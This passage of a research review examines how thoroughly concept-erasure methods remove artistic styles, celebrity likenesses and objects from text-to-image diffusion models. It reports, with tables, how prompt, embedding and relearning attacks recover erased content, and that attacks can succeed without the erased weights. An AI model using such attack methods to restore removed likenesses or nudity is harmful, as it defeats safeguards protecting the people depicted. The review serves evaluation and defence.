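RECORD, the prompt attack by Beerens and colleagues, requires access to the weights of both the erased and the original model. Their classifier, which picks from about 50 painters, labeled 99.4% of the unedited model's pictures as Van Gogh. The table shows the same percentage after erasure. SPM is an eraser that adds a small trained module for each concept. The last column gives the result of the better of two embedding attacks.

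| Eraser | No attack | RECORD, 16 tokens | RECORD, 64 tokens | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 3.4% | 26.2% | 64.0% | 99.8% |
| FMN | 17.6% | 53.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| AC | 32.2% | 89.6% | 94.0% | 100% |
| SPM | 45.4% | 85.6% | 95.6% | 100% |
| UCE | 52.8% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.8% | 13.6% | 33.0% | 92.8% |

Some of these models would have looked much safer if tested only with UnlearnDiffAtk, an older attack. Also using 64 tokens, it succeeded only 5.4% of the time against ESD and did worse than the plain prompt against UCE. Input length matters too. RECORD's success rate against ESD more than doubled when the input grew from 16 to 64 tokens.

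The embedding results suggest that these models can still produce nearly all of Van Gogh's style, but not that they produce it the same way as before erasure. Beerens and colleagues compared activity inside the network and found that the activity for recovered Van Gogh pictures was as far from the original model's activity for Van Gogh as the activity for an unrelated request was. They conclude that erasure leaves the information in place and changes how the network responds to text. As with the vectors that Pham and colleagues learned, the recovered style may be only a mix of more general features.

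Jiang and colleagues tested ReFlux on Flux. ReFlux is a relearning attack that trains a small set of additional weights. After the attack, Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three predictions for 68% of pictures when the style had been erased with AC, 28% with EraseAnything and 22% with ESD. The figures for Picasso were 100%, 74% and 90%. Without an attack, the rates were 2% to 12% for Van Gogh and 10% to 18% for Picasso.

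The paper gives no style rates for unedited Flux, so these figures can't show how much of each style survived erasure. ReFlux may also add style that unedited Flux lacked. With ReFlux, the classifier ranked Picasso first for up to 68% of pictures, whereas Tae and colleagues found that a similar classifier never ranked him first for unedited Flux. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for text instead of retraining the model, put Picasso in the top three in 62% to 92% of cases, so retraining had only a modest advantage.

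Jiang and colleagues also found that the attack strengthened the signal most in the network's middle and late layers for Van Gogh, and in the early and final layers for nudity. Van Gogh was the only style compared, so the pattern may not hold for other styles.

### Is style the hardest concept to erase?

*ACE* (Carter, 2025) calls artistic style "arguably the hardest task" in concept erasure, because the model must lose the ability to imitate an artist but still draw everything else. Its eraser, also called ACE, removed ten famous artists. The average CLIP similarity between the pictures and a description of the artist's style fell from 0.31 to 0.06 for the erased artists, but only from 0.30 to about 0.29 for artists it was meant to keep. The gap in similarity between kept and erased artists was 0.23, compared with 0.20 for MACE and 0.05 to 0.1 for earlier methods. Human raters identified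 none of ACE's pictures as Van Gogh.

These results don't support the claim very well. If ACE works as described, style was no harder to remove than nudity, since ACE still produced explicit pictures for 1.1% of prompts, down from 14.7%. Carter reports no attacks on erased styles and doesn't say how many people rated the pictures or how many pictures they saw. The paper describes 0% as the level of random guessing, but people guessing on a yes-or-no question would sometimes say yes.

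The CLIP score of 0.06 is also suspiciously low. On the same scale, the best results for Van Gogh are about 0.24 in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) and 0.21 in *Obliviate*. In the *ActErase* tests, one eraser damaged the model so badly that its pictures no longer resembled normal output, but they still scored about 0.14 against their captions. Different CLIP versions and prompts could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

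The rival view, that nudity is hardest, finds some support under ordinary prompts. In EMMA, unsafe content survived MACE, ESD and UCE better than styles did. Under RECORD, however, the order depends on the eraser:

| Concept | ESD | SPM | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 3 → 64% | 45 → 96% | 1 → 33% |
| Nudity | 49 → 71% | 50 → 69% | 38 → 39% |
| Church | 20 → 75% | 85 → 92% | 2 → 57% |
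| Parachute | 1 → 45% | 30 → 60% | 0 → 36% |
| Garbage truck | 6 → 39% | 28 → 66% | 0 → 50% |

Van Gogh has the highest final rate under SPM and the lowest under AdvUnlearn. The attack raises the rate far more for Van Gogh than for nudity in all three columns. Nudity's rate starts high partly because this classifier compares it with so few alternatives. So neither style nor nudity is consistently the hardest to keep erased. Carter's claim is stronger if "hardest" means hardest to remove without harming other concepts.

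### What happens to other artists

Painters learn from each other, and their styles overlap. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) shows that erasing Edgar Degas's style visibly changes images in the style of Mary Cassatt, a fellow impressionist. Less closely related styles can change too. In the examples in *ForceForget* (2026), ESD, AC and two other methods strongly altered Picasso's style when they erased Van Gogh's.

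To see how far such damage spreads, Zhang and colleagues chose 24 other concepts for each erased one, with eight near it, eight at a middling distance and eight far away. Near concepts accounted for 34.5% of the total damage from erasing a style and 39.4% from erasing an object. An even spread would give 33.3%, so damage from erasing a style hardly depended on distance. A list of similar painters to protect, which many erasers use, would therefore miss much of what needs protecting. These shares don't show whether erasing styles caused more damage in total than erasing objects.

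Zhang and colleagues suspect that styles are spread more widely through the network. They took the 16 cross-attention layers of an erased model and put them into the original model one at a time. If p_u is layer u's share of the total erasing effect, their measure of spread is

N = 1 ÷ (16 · Σ p_u²),

which equals 1 when every layer contributes equally and 1/16 when one layer does all the work. The averages were 0.70 for styles, 0.64 for objects and 0.23 for celebrities. The difference between styles and objects is real in direction but small, and it hardly justifies treating styles as a completely different kind of target. The much lower figure for celebrities may partly reflect the detector, since the researchers used face recognition for them and CLIP for the other two.

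Figures for damage can mislead in the same way as attack success rates. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* measures how much an erasure changes pictures in other styles with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which grows as two sets of pictures become less alike. For the paper's own eraser, the distances are:

| Erased artist | Van Gogh | Picasso | Monet | Warhol | Caravaggio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
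| Van Gogh | – | 5.86 | 2.44 | 8.59 | 4.80 |
| Picasso | 5.18 | – | 1.69 | 7.53 | 4.36 |
| Monet | 5.85 | 5.46 | – | 7.21 | 4.22 |

Warhol's pictures change most and Monet's least whichever artist is erased, even when it is Van Gogh, whose style is much closer to Monet's than to Warhol's. The ranking therefore mainly reflects how much each artist's pictures tend to vary. The effect of similarity appears only when the same artist is compared across erasures. Monet's distance is 44% larger when the eraser removes Van Gogh instead of Picasso, while Warhol's is only 14% larger and Caravaggio's 10%.

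The standard choice of artists also hides this kind of damage. In the human study from *Concept Removal Guidance*, people recognised the other painters about as often after most of the methods as before, but those painters were Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio, whose styles are not close to Van Gogh's.

Overlap between styles limits how far erasure can go, because much of what makes an artist's style recognisable is shared by a whole movement. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) treats "impressionism" as a natural replacement for Monet. A model that makes this replacement can still produce broken brushstrokes, outdoor light and bright colour, so an attacker may need little more to get something close to a Monet. Removing those features too would erase the styles of Degas, Cassatt and the rest of the movement. Lu and colleagues, in their study of when concepts count as erased, ask whether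 removing Van Gogh should also remove Edvard Munch, and whether removing Munch should then remove Van Gogh, but current methods don't allow that much control.

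## How well the likenesses of real people stay erased

A likeness has a clearer boundary than a style. Van Gogh's brushwork overlaps with that of his contemporaries, but apart from lookalikes, a picture either shows Tom Cruise or it doesn't. A likeness is also harder to bring back with text. Describing brushstrokes and colours can recover a painter's style, but no ordinary description of a face picks out one person among billions, so a prompt has to rely mainly on the person's name.

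### One face, one name

Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 very reliably produces a celebrity's likeness when the prompt gives the name. Liu and colleagues' RealEra study tested five celebrities, and the GIPHY detector recognised the right person in 97% to 100% of pictures. When a role or title replaced the name, the average fell to 30%. For ten everyday objects, using a synonym lowered the recognition rate only from 99% to 84%, though this was measured with CLIP instead of the GIPHY detector.

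Plain descriptions work even less well, as EMMA's base rate of 7.5% for described celebrities showed, so a low rate after erasure proves little.

An erased fictional character can return when a prompt describes his appearance instead of naming him. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to score each generated picture's resemblance to a reference image as a percentage. After UCE had erased the video-game character Mario, pictures from simple prompts with his name scored 10%, but those from a description of his clothes, moustache and surroundings scored 77%. Mario's appearance is largely a costume, which can be described in one sentence in a way that a film star's face cannot. The researchers mention "the first Black U.S. president" as a way round an erased name, but they tested prompts without a name only for Mario.

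### Roles, titles and films

A user avoiding a celebrity's name would more likely mention a film role, a job or a title than describe a face. The table shows how often such references produced the right person in the RealEra tests.

| Person and reference | Unedited | AC | MACE | ESD | RealEra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Lawrence, *Hunger Games* role | 82.1% | 48.2% | 26.0% | 1.5% | 11.6% |
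| Elon Musk, founder of two named companies | 43.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tom Cruise, *Mission: Impossible* role | 20.7% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Leonardo DiCaprio, *Titanic* role | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mariah Carey, honorary title | 0.7% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |

Only the first three references worked well enough beforehand to test an eraser. AC and MACE almost completely removed Jennifer Lawrence under her own name (0% and 0.5%), but the name of her character, Katniss Everdeen, still produced her at 59% and 32% of the original rate. That name is unusual and probably appears mostly beside Lawrence's face, so it may work as a second name for her, whereas "Jack" from *Titanic* is a name many other people share. Musk fits this explanation less well, because his company names were also distinctive and worked in 43% of pictures before erasure, yet every eraser reduced that to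 zero.

To cover such references, RealEra adds random changes to the name's text vector during training, so that the edit also reaches nearby vectors. This helped with Lawrence, but with Cruise RealEra did no better than MACE. ESD seems to do better than either, but some of its success may come from drawing faces badly. After it erased Lawrence, the detector recognised other celebrities in only 50% of their pictures, down from 97%.

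The rates may also leave out some pictures in which the model failed to draw a face. Liu and colleagues generated 200 pictures per named celebrity, but figures such as 97.49% don't correspond to a whole number of pictures out of 200, so they probably excluded those in which the detector found no face.

### Erasing many people at once

A company that honoured removal requests would have to erase many people while keeping everyone else. The usual test comes from the MACE paper, which lists 100 celebrities to erase and 100 to keep. In *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested their eraser, CPE, by erasing 50 celebrities from that collection and checking 100 others.

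| Eraser | Erased people recognised | Kept people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| FMN | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| ESD-u | 21.2% | 28.2% |
| ESD-x | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 34.4% |
| MACE | 3.3% | 84.6% |
| CPE | 0.4% | 88.3% |

FMN and both versions of ESD affected the kept people almost as much as the erased ones. With ESD-x, 7.3% of the erased people's pictures were still recognisable, but so were only a tenth of the kept people's. UCE removed its targets almost perfectly, but it also lost most of the kept people.

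Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for this damage. Many erasers add a fixed change ΔW to the matrices that turn text into keys and values. A kept prompt with text vectors E then shifts by ΔW·E. If the vectors for kept concepts fall into groups with centres μ_r, and scatter randomly around them, the average squared shift is

C‖ΔW‖² + Σ π_r‖ΔWμ_r‖²,

where π_r is the share of concepts in group r and C grows with the scatter. The first term depends only on the size of the edit, so a larger edit shifts kept concepts more, whatever its direction. However, a shifted key or value doesn't necessarily produce a different face, and MACE kept most people recognisable with edits of this type. CPE multiplies the change by a gate that should open only for the erased person. The gate has to consider the whole name, because Bill Clinton and Bill Murray share a first name.

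MACE's 84.6% may also overstate how well it preserves everyone else. According to Lee and colleagues, MACE used the remaining celebrities as examples to preserve during training. When they erased 100 artists instead, MACE reduced recognition of the 100 kept celebrities from 91% to 11%, while CPE left it at 90%. The two experiments erased different things, but the contrast suggests that people who aren't on a protected list could fare much worse than those in the standard test.

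Erasing more people can do much more damage to the likenesses of those who weren't erased. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues found that other celebrities' average resemblance score was 80% after ESD erased only the actor Henry Cavill, but 32% after it erased ten people. With UCE, the score fell from 89% to 31%.

Diversified Unlearning changes what the eraser trains on. For most erasers, it uses 20 sets of prompts per person, pairing prompts such as Cavill waving with the same scene showing an unnamed man. For UCE, it mixes a little of a related phrase, such as "a man", into the name's vector. The table gives resemblance scores for ten erased celebrities and 15 kept ones, first with the standard method and then with the diversified version. The erasers AP and AGE choose their preserved or replacement concepts automatically. The ACE listed here is unrelated to Carter's.

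| Eraser | Erased people | Kept people |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 → 5.5% | 31.7 → 46.2% |
| UCE | 4.5 → 2.8% | 31.4 → 24.4% |
| AP | 13.6 → 6.1% | 15.0 → 51.2% |
| AGE | 18.8 → 12.6% | 7.0 → 12.6% |
| ACE | 29.5 → 13.5% | 76.7 → 75.1% |

The erased people's scores fell with all five erasers, and the kept people's scores rose with three, though standard AGE did so much damage that its images of erased celebrities were better likenesses than its images of kept ones. The test prompts range from a bare name to scenes with several people. Standard ESD, AP and AGE did better than their diversified versions on bare names but worse once the prompts added context. An edit trained only on a person's name can therefore fail to block that person's likeness even when the prompt includes the name.

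These percentages are average scores, so they don't show how many pictures contained the person. The judge gives a picture one point out of four, or 25%, if someone in it matches the celebrity only in broad traits such as gender or age group. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues give no score for the unedited model.

Leaving the weights alone avoids much of the damage to other people. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, edit the prompt's text vectors before the generator receives them:

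e′ = e − ρ(e_c − e_∅).

Here e is the prompt, e_c is the person to erase and e_∅ is an empty prompt. The method estimates ρ, a number between 0 and 1, from how strongly the prompt points towards that person. If several erased people appear in a prompt, it subtracts one combined vector for them. If it detects none, it leaves the prompt unchanged, so adding people to the erasure list needn't affect those who aren't on it.

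After Semantic Surgery erased 100 celebrities, the detector recognised them in about 0.5% of pictures, and it recognised the 100 kept celebrities in 93.6%. Xiong and colleagues combine the two results in a harmonic mean, which is high only if both erasure and preservation work. Semantic Surgery scored 0.965, compared with 0.892 for MACE and 0.554 for UCE, whose results come from the MACE paper. But anyone who has the model's code can skip the erasure step, just as they can switch off an image filter. The test also didn't include indirect references to celebrities, which would be harder for the method to detect in a prompt.

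Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring is a recent attempt to protect other people while still editing the weights. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, erased Barack Obama, Rihanna, Margot Robbie and David Beckham one at a time. Their method trains the key and value matrices with two main penalties:

push = max(cos(Wp, W₀p) − m, 0)

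pull = max(0.4 − cos(Wp, W₀g) ÷ cos(W₀p, W₀g), 0)

W₀ is an original matrix, W is its edited version, p is the vector for the celebrity's name, and g is the vector for "person". The push penalty moves the name's representation away from the original until the similarity between the two drops to m, a value the developer chooses. The pull penalty makes the name keep at least 40% of its original similarity to "person". The aim is to remove Obama without damaging what his name shares with other people's names.

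None of the erasers in this comparison could use the 50 kept celebrities during training, so it avoids the problem with MACE's protected list. For celebrities, no rival method gave both better erasure and better preservation. But Chatthee and colleagues measured preservation by comparing whole sets of pictures statistically, and didn't check whether each kept person was still recognisable.

### Attacks on erased faces

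Chatthee and colleagues attacked only their models with nudity erased, not those with celebrities erased, arguing that nudity is more vulnerable because so many related prompts can express it. The UnlearnDiffAtk prompt attack succeeded 83% of the time against their method and an embedding attack 20%, but neither figure measures how well Obama or Rihanna would stay erased.

Lee and colleagues attacked six of their 50 erased celebrities with Ring-A-Bell, and used the same attack on nudity and Van Gogh:

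| Eraser | Six celebrities | Nudity | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 58% | 81% | 14% |
| ESD | 30% | 62% | 6% |
| MACE | 29% | 4% | 2% |
| UCE | 0% | 35% | 2% |
| CPE | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Likenesses returned far more often than nudity or Van Gogh's style after MACE, but less often than nudity after FMN, ESD and UCE. The columns are hard to compare because the detectors differ, and Lee and colleagues don't report how often these six people appeared without an attack. The attack may have contributed nothing to FMN's 58%, since ordinary prompts already produced likenesses at a rate of 60% across the full group of 50 people. With MACE, ordinary prompts produced a rate of only 3% for that group, so the attack probably did bring some faces back.

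A narrow concept can still be easy to recover for an attacker with more access. UnlearnDiffAtk had a 98% success rate in recovering Taylor Swift's likeness after ESD had erased it. Attackers who supply photographs of a person don't need the person's name, and the 2023 embedding attack restored two actors about as fully as it restored objects. But the photographs contain almost everything that makes a person recognisable, so the face may come from them rather than from the model.

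An attack that changes only the noise during generation avoids that doubt, because it supplies no picture of the person. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues tried such an attack on their ten erased celebrities. Compared with the main test, resemblance scores rose from 12% to 28% for ESD and from 14% to 40% for AP. The diversified versions scored 12% and 15% under the attack. The increases are approximate because the attack used 400 prompts and the main test used 2,000. Because the scoring is lenient, an average of 28% could come from a few clear portraits of the celebrities or from many pictures of people who look vaguely like them.

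When ESD was used to erase five objects together, the same kind of attack raised their detection rate from about 11% to 26%. The relative increase was similar to that for celebrities, although a classifier judged whether the objects were present.

### People who are not famous

Almost nothing is known about how well erasure works for people who aren't famous. The GIPHY detector recognises only celebrities, and researchers usually choose people whom the unedited model already draws well. The choice of celebrities can also be narrow. Chatthee and colleagues point out that *SuMa* tested only three people, all white male public figures.

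The original model probably never linked most private individuals' names to their faces, so prompting it with a name would not produce the person's likeness before or after erasure. The more realistic risk is that someone teaches the model a face from photographs, which erasing the name does not prevent.

How well erasure works is harder to predict for local politicians, journalists and minor performers. A model may have seen enough pictures of them to produce a partial likeness, but perhaps too few to do so reliably from the name. Many of them also share a name with other people, which could make an edit based on the name less precise. Measuring this would require a judge that can compare faces without a fixed list of celebrities. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues used one that needs only a reference photograph, but the real people they tested were all celebrities.

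## Whether concrete objects are removed more thoroughly

Objects should be the easiest kind of concept to erase. Each has a common noun with a clear referent, and it is easier to judge whether a picture contains a parachute than whether it has a particular style. ESD's near-perfect score on the ten Imagenette classes before any attack fits this expectation.

Researchers still rely on much the same test. *HyperErase* (2026) generates 500 images for each of ten ImageNet objects from a single prompt template and checks them with the same kind of classifier, a ResNet-50. This test is easy for erasure methods to pass because the prompt is little more than the object's name, which is what most of them train on. Many classes are also narrow, such as "garbage truck" or "English springer", so an image of something similar doesn't count as a failed erasure.

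### Prompts that name the object

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *EraseBench*, later published as *Erasing More Than Intended?*. They erased ten objects and 15 artists from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They tested each concept with at least ten prompts, from short phrases to elaborate scenes, and generated ten images per prompt. They used CLIP to judge whether each image showed the concept. Receler, one of the five erasure methods they tested, adds small layers after the cross-attention layers and trains them against attack prompts.

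| Eraser | Erased object, own name | Its synonyms and sub-kinds | Similar objects to keep | Erased artist | Similar artists to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |
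| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |

Erased objects appeared under their own names far more often here than in the Imagenette test, and they were not removed more thoroughly than artists. The surviving share was 28% for objects and 21% for artists after ESD, and 48% and 29% after UCE. The other three erasers removed objects somewhat more thoroughly than artists. With so few concepts, any of these gaps could be due to chance.

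Objects do have one advantage in this table, since erasing them does less harm to similar concepts. After ESD, the model drew similar objects at 78% of the original rate but similar artists at only 58%, and the other erasers show the same pattern. A detector misses some of the harm, though. Eleven people compared pairs of pictures of concepts that UCE was supposed to leave alone, and they preferred the unedited model's picture for quality in 74% of their answers. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for ESD. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of objects drawn in many styles, ESD left other concepts largely intact when it removed styles but did much more damage when it removed objects. The two studies may have used different versions of ESD.

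Erasers remove some everyday objects more thoroughly than others, even when the prompt names the object. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten classes, including birds, dogs, ships and cars. On average, the share of pictures showing the named object fell from 96% to 26% with ESD, 18% with UCE and 15% with Receler. Cars were the hardest class for all three erasers, still appearing in 59% of pictures with ESD, 44% with UCE and 51% with Receler. Weng and colleagues suggest that cars are hard to erase because they look so varied, but dogs also look varied, and Receler left them in only 2% of pictures.

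A prompt that names an erased object usually fails to produce it, but the removal is clean only for narrow classes and plain prompts. In EraseBench's wider range of prompts, the object still appeared in between one in twelve and two in five pictures, and artists' styles reappeared about as often.

### What remains after erasing "vehicle"

Nouns for objects form hierarchies. A car is a vehicle, and a red car is a car. Someone who asks for vehicles to be removed presumably wants all of these removed, but an edit trained on the word "vehicle" carries over to "car" only if the two words affect the network in similar ways.

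*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE) to measure this. It covers 79 everyday COCO classes in 11 groups. Each prompt names an object and can specify one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or omit any of these. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total, with four images per prompt. The six erasers tested were ESD, UCE, MACE, SPM, AdvUnlearn and RECE, which extends UCE by repeatedly finding and removing input vectors that still produce the concept.

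In one experiment, researchers erased the name of a group and then prompted for its members, such as a car or a red car. CLIP sorted each picture into one of the 11 groups.

| Erased group | Members drawn by unedited model | Members drawn after erasure, range over six erasers |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% |
| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% |
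| Appliance | 91.0% | 87.8–91.0% |
| Outdoor | 91.0% | 88.9–93.3% |
| Sports | 88.3% | 81.0–84.8% |
| Electronic | 86.0% | 78.6–81.2% |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% |

In eight of the groups, members kept at least 91% of their original rate whichever eraser Saha and colleagues used. The test is unfair for groups such as "outdoor" and "accessory", which are named after dataset headings. Few people would expect erasing "outdoor" to remove stop signs. But "vehicle", "animal", "food" and "furniture" are ordinary nouns for their members, and erasing them had almost no effect on those members either.

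Erasing the object itself works much better. With "car" erased instead of "vehicle", the rate for the object and its 63 variants fell from about 92% to between 23% and 35%. For each eraser, CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures gave rates within about three points of each other, so the choice of detector matters little here. The rate rose as the prompt moved further from the plain name. In one example, four erasers removed "a bird", but all four models still drew "a red bird".

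EraseBench's results for synonyms and sub-kinds support the same conclusion. For an erased cat, these were "kitten", "tabby", "Siamese" and "British shorthair". When prompts used such terms instead of the object's own name, ESD's rate rose from 24.5% to 50.5%. AdvUnlearn's rose from 8.7% to 39.1%, so its training against attack prompts evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to synonyms and sub-kinds.

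A developer could list an object's variants and erase them all. Saha and colleagues tried this with phrases such as "red couch" and "large couch", and then prompted for a couch with no adjective. Erasing the 63 variants one after another suppressed couches more effectively than erasing them all in one edit, after which models still drew couches. But they measured only how often the target appeared, and 63 successive edits could considerably damage the models' ability to draw other things.

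Erasure can also move an object's attributes to other objects in the picture. Saha and colleagues prompted for two objects and gave an attribute only to the erased one, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant". The model wrongly gave the attribute to the other object in about 36% of pictures before erasure and 52% to 62% after. With "bench" erased, the network's attention for the word "wooden" moved to a bird in the same prompt, and the model drew a wooden bird. The bench did not return, but the result shows that the edit removed one word's effect and left the rest of the phrase active.

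SEE may overstate the damage to other objects. In its tests, pictures of objects that should have been unaffected matched their prompts only 53% to 68% of the time after erasure, down from 92% before. EMMA's figure for unrelated objects after ESD was 88%. But SEE's score covers colours, sizes and materials as well as objects, so a white bus counts as a failure if the prompt asked for a red one.

Objects are not removed thoroughly when prompts avoid the erased name. With MACE, UCE and ESD, EMMA's long descriptions still produced them at a third to half of the original rate. Users can also easily get around an object's erasure by asking for a specific breed or model, an option they don't have with a celebrity's face.

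### From golf balls to parachutes

Objects differ in how they behave under attack, and averages don't capture this variation. The table shows how often the embedding attack by Pham and colleagues brought back each of the ten Imagenette classes. Before the attack, ESD's rate was below 1% for every class.

| Object | Unedited model | ESD, attacked | ESD, surviving share | UCE, attacked | FMN, attacked | AC, attacked | Selective Amnesia, attacked |
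|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.4% | 6.2% | 97% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Golf ball | 96.2% | 28.6% | 30% | 18.6% | 74.4% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| English springer | 93.6% | 48.2% | 51% | 69.6% | 0.0% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Garbage truck | 83.2% | 57.0% | 69% | 89.6% | 69.6% | 79.4% | 35.4% |
| Tench | 79.6% | 59.7% | 75% | 20.6% | 60.6% | 29.4% | 16.0% |
| Chain saw | 68.6% | 64.0% | 93% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
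| Gas pump | 76.6% | 73.8% | 96% | 73.0% | 80.4% | 31.2% | 54.8% |
| French horn | 99.3% | 81.6% | 82% | 99.4% | 59.0% | 66.6% | 87.0% |
| Church | 79.6% | 87.4% | 110% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 72.6% | 65.6% |
| Parachute | 96.2% | 94.2% | 98% | 94.2% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 78.6% |

With ESD, the rates after the attack range from 6.2% to 94.2%. The lowest is for the cassette player, which the classifier recognised in only 6.4% of the unedited model's pictures, so the attack brought it back almost to its original level. The classifier may be labelling many cassette players as "tape player", a separate ImageNet class. Only the golf ball stayed mostly erased. The unedited model drew it 96.2% of the time, and the attack recovered less than a third of that.

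Even without the cassette player, the best and worst objects are 66 points apart, whereas ESD's averages for objects and for the two actors under this attack differ by less than a point. The gap between nudity and the average object under the UnlearnDiffAtk prompt attack is about 33 points, half the spread among objects.

Some of the spread may be luck, because all 500 pictures of a class seem to depend on one learned vector, and one failed search would lower the whole rate. But some objects behave consistently. Parachutes returned in at least 78.6% of pictures with all five erasers, while golf balls returned in fewer than 30% with three of them. Churches and parachutes also returned more often than tench and garbage trucks when UnlearnDiffAtk was used on ESD. Other results depend on the eraser. For example, the English springer returned in 69.6% of pictures with UCE and 8.2% with Selective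 Amnesia.

M-ErasureBench shows a similar spread among broader classes. Attack prompts raised ESD's average from 26% to 67%, and vectors learned on the erased model raised it to 91%. Attack prompts left Receler's average at 15%, but learned vectors raised it to 56%. That 56% combines 18% for birds with 92% for dogs, though their rates were 3% and 2% when prompts named them, so a low rate before an attack is a poor predictor of the rate after one.

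An attacker may not need the erased model's weights. Weng and colleagues also learned vectors on the unedited model, which anyone can download, and used them on the erased models. The erased objects returned in 41% of pictures with ESD, 36% with UCE and 12% with Receler.

Some newer results suggest that objects are removed more thoroughly. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li and colleagues erased "gun" from three versions of Stable Diffusion with their own method, and two prompt attacks then succeeded only 2% to 10% of the time. However, this result covers only one object and no embedding attack, and Receler's results on dogs show how much leaving out embedding attacks can matter. In tests covering several objects, recovery depends more on the particular object and eraser than on the concept being an object.

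### Steering away from an object or losing it

Why would an object vanish under its own name but return so readily by other routes? The distinction that Lu and colleagues draw in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, between steering away from a concept and losing it, offers an answer. Bayes' rule makes it more precise. The probability that a model draws image x for prompt c is

P(x|c) ∝ P(x) · P(c|x),

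where P(x) is how likely the model is to draw x with no prompt, and P(c|x) is how well x fits the prompt.

*Guidance-based avoidance* interferes with the second factor. The word "church" no longer steers the picture towards churches, but the model can still draw them as well as before. *Destruction-based removal* lowers P(x) for every picture of a church, so the model is unlikely to produce one whatever the input. The word may still steer the picture towards churches, but the model then produces something similar that it can still draw.

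The two mechanisms should leave different replacements. If the model avoids the concept, the word no longer steers the picture and the results should vary, as they do with an empty prompt. If the word still steers towards a missing object, the model should keep producing the same closely related one. Lu and colleagues looked at pictures made at increasing strengths of erasure and found varied replacements with ESD and more consistent ones with two harsher methods, gradient ascent and task vectors. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training so that pictures of the concept become less likely. The task vector method trains a copy of the model further on the concept, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues caution that avoidance can also produce consistent replacements, so this test alone can't show which mechanism is at work.

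They then tried to recover ten erased objects and three erased styles. The classifier rates below cover only the objects, so they can't be used to compare objects with styles. STEREO is an erasure method that searches for prompts that still produce the erased concept and trains the model against them.

| Test | Unedited | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | RECE | STEREO | Task vector | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
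| Object's name | – | 3.6% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Embedding attack | – | 65.9% | 31.8% | 71.2% | 58.2% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | – | 21.0% | 16.6% | 26.8% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Original model draws first 5 of 50 steps | 78.0% | 37.8% | 32.5% | 42.7% | 36.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Original model draws first 10 steps | 78.0% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 62.1% | 45.4% | 21.2% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
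| Centre of picture masked | 77.7% | 69.1% | 68.5% | 69.1% | 68.2% | 63.8% | 66.8% | 61.7% |
| Extra noise, best of 24 | – | 30.7% | 27.7% | 21.9% | 13.0% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.7% |
| Unrelated objects | – | 71.3% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 71.7% | 52.8% | 60.4% | 52.2% |

The most informative results come from pictures that the original model starts and the erased model finishes. When the original model ran the first five steps, ESD-u completed the object in 32.5% of pictures and UCE in 42.7%. Those steps supply some of the object's outline, but the object almost never appeared when gradient ascent or task vectors had been used to erase it, so ESD-u and UCE must draw most of the object from what they retained. General damage can't explain the contrast, because the model edited by gradient ascent still drew unrelated objects in 52.2% of pictures.

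The masked pictures are much weaker evidence. The mask covered a 225-pixel-wide square in the middle of a 512-pixel-wide picture, or 19% of the area, and the classifier saw the whole picture, so most of a church would still be visible. Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to score the filled-in patch alone. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. These scores separate the erasers much better than the classifier rates do.

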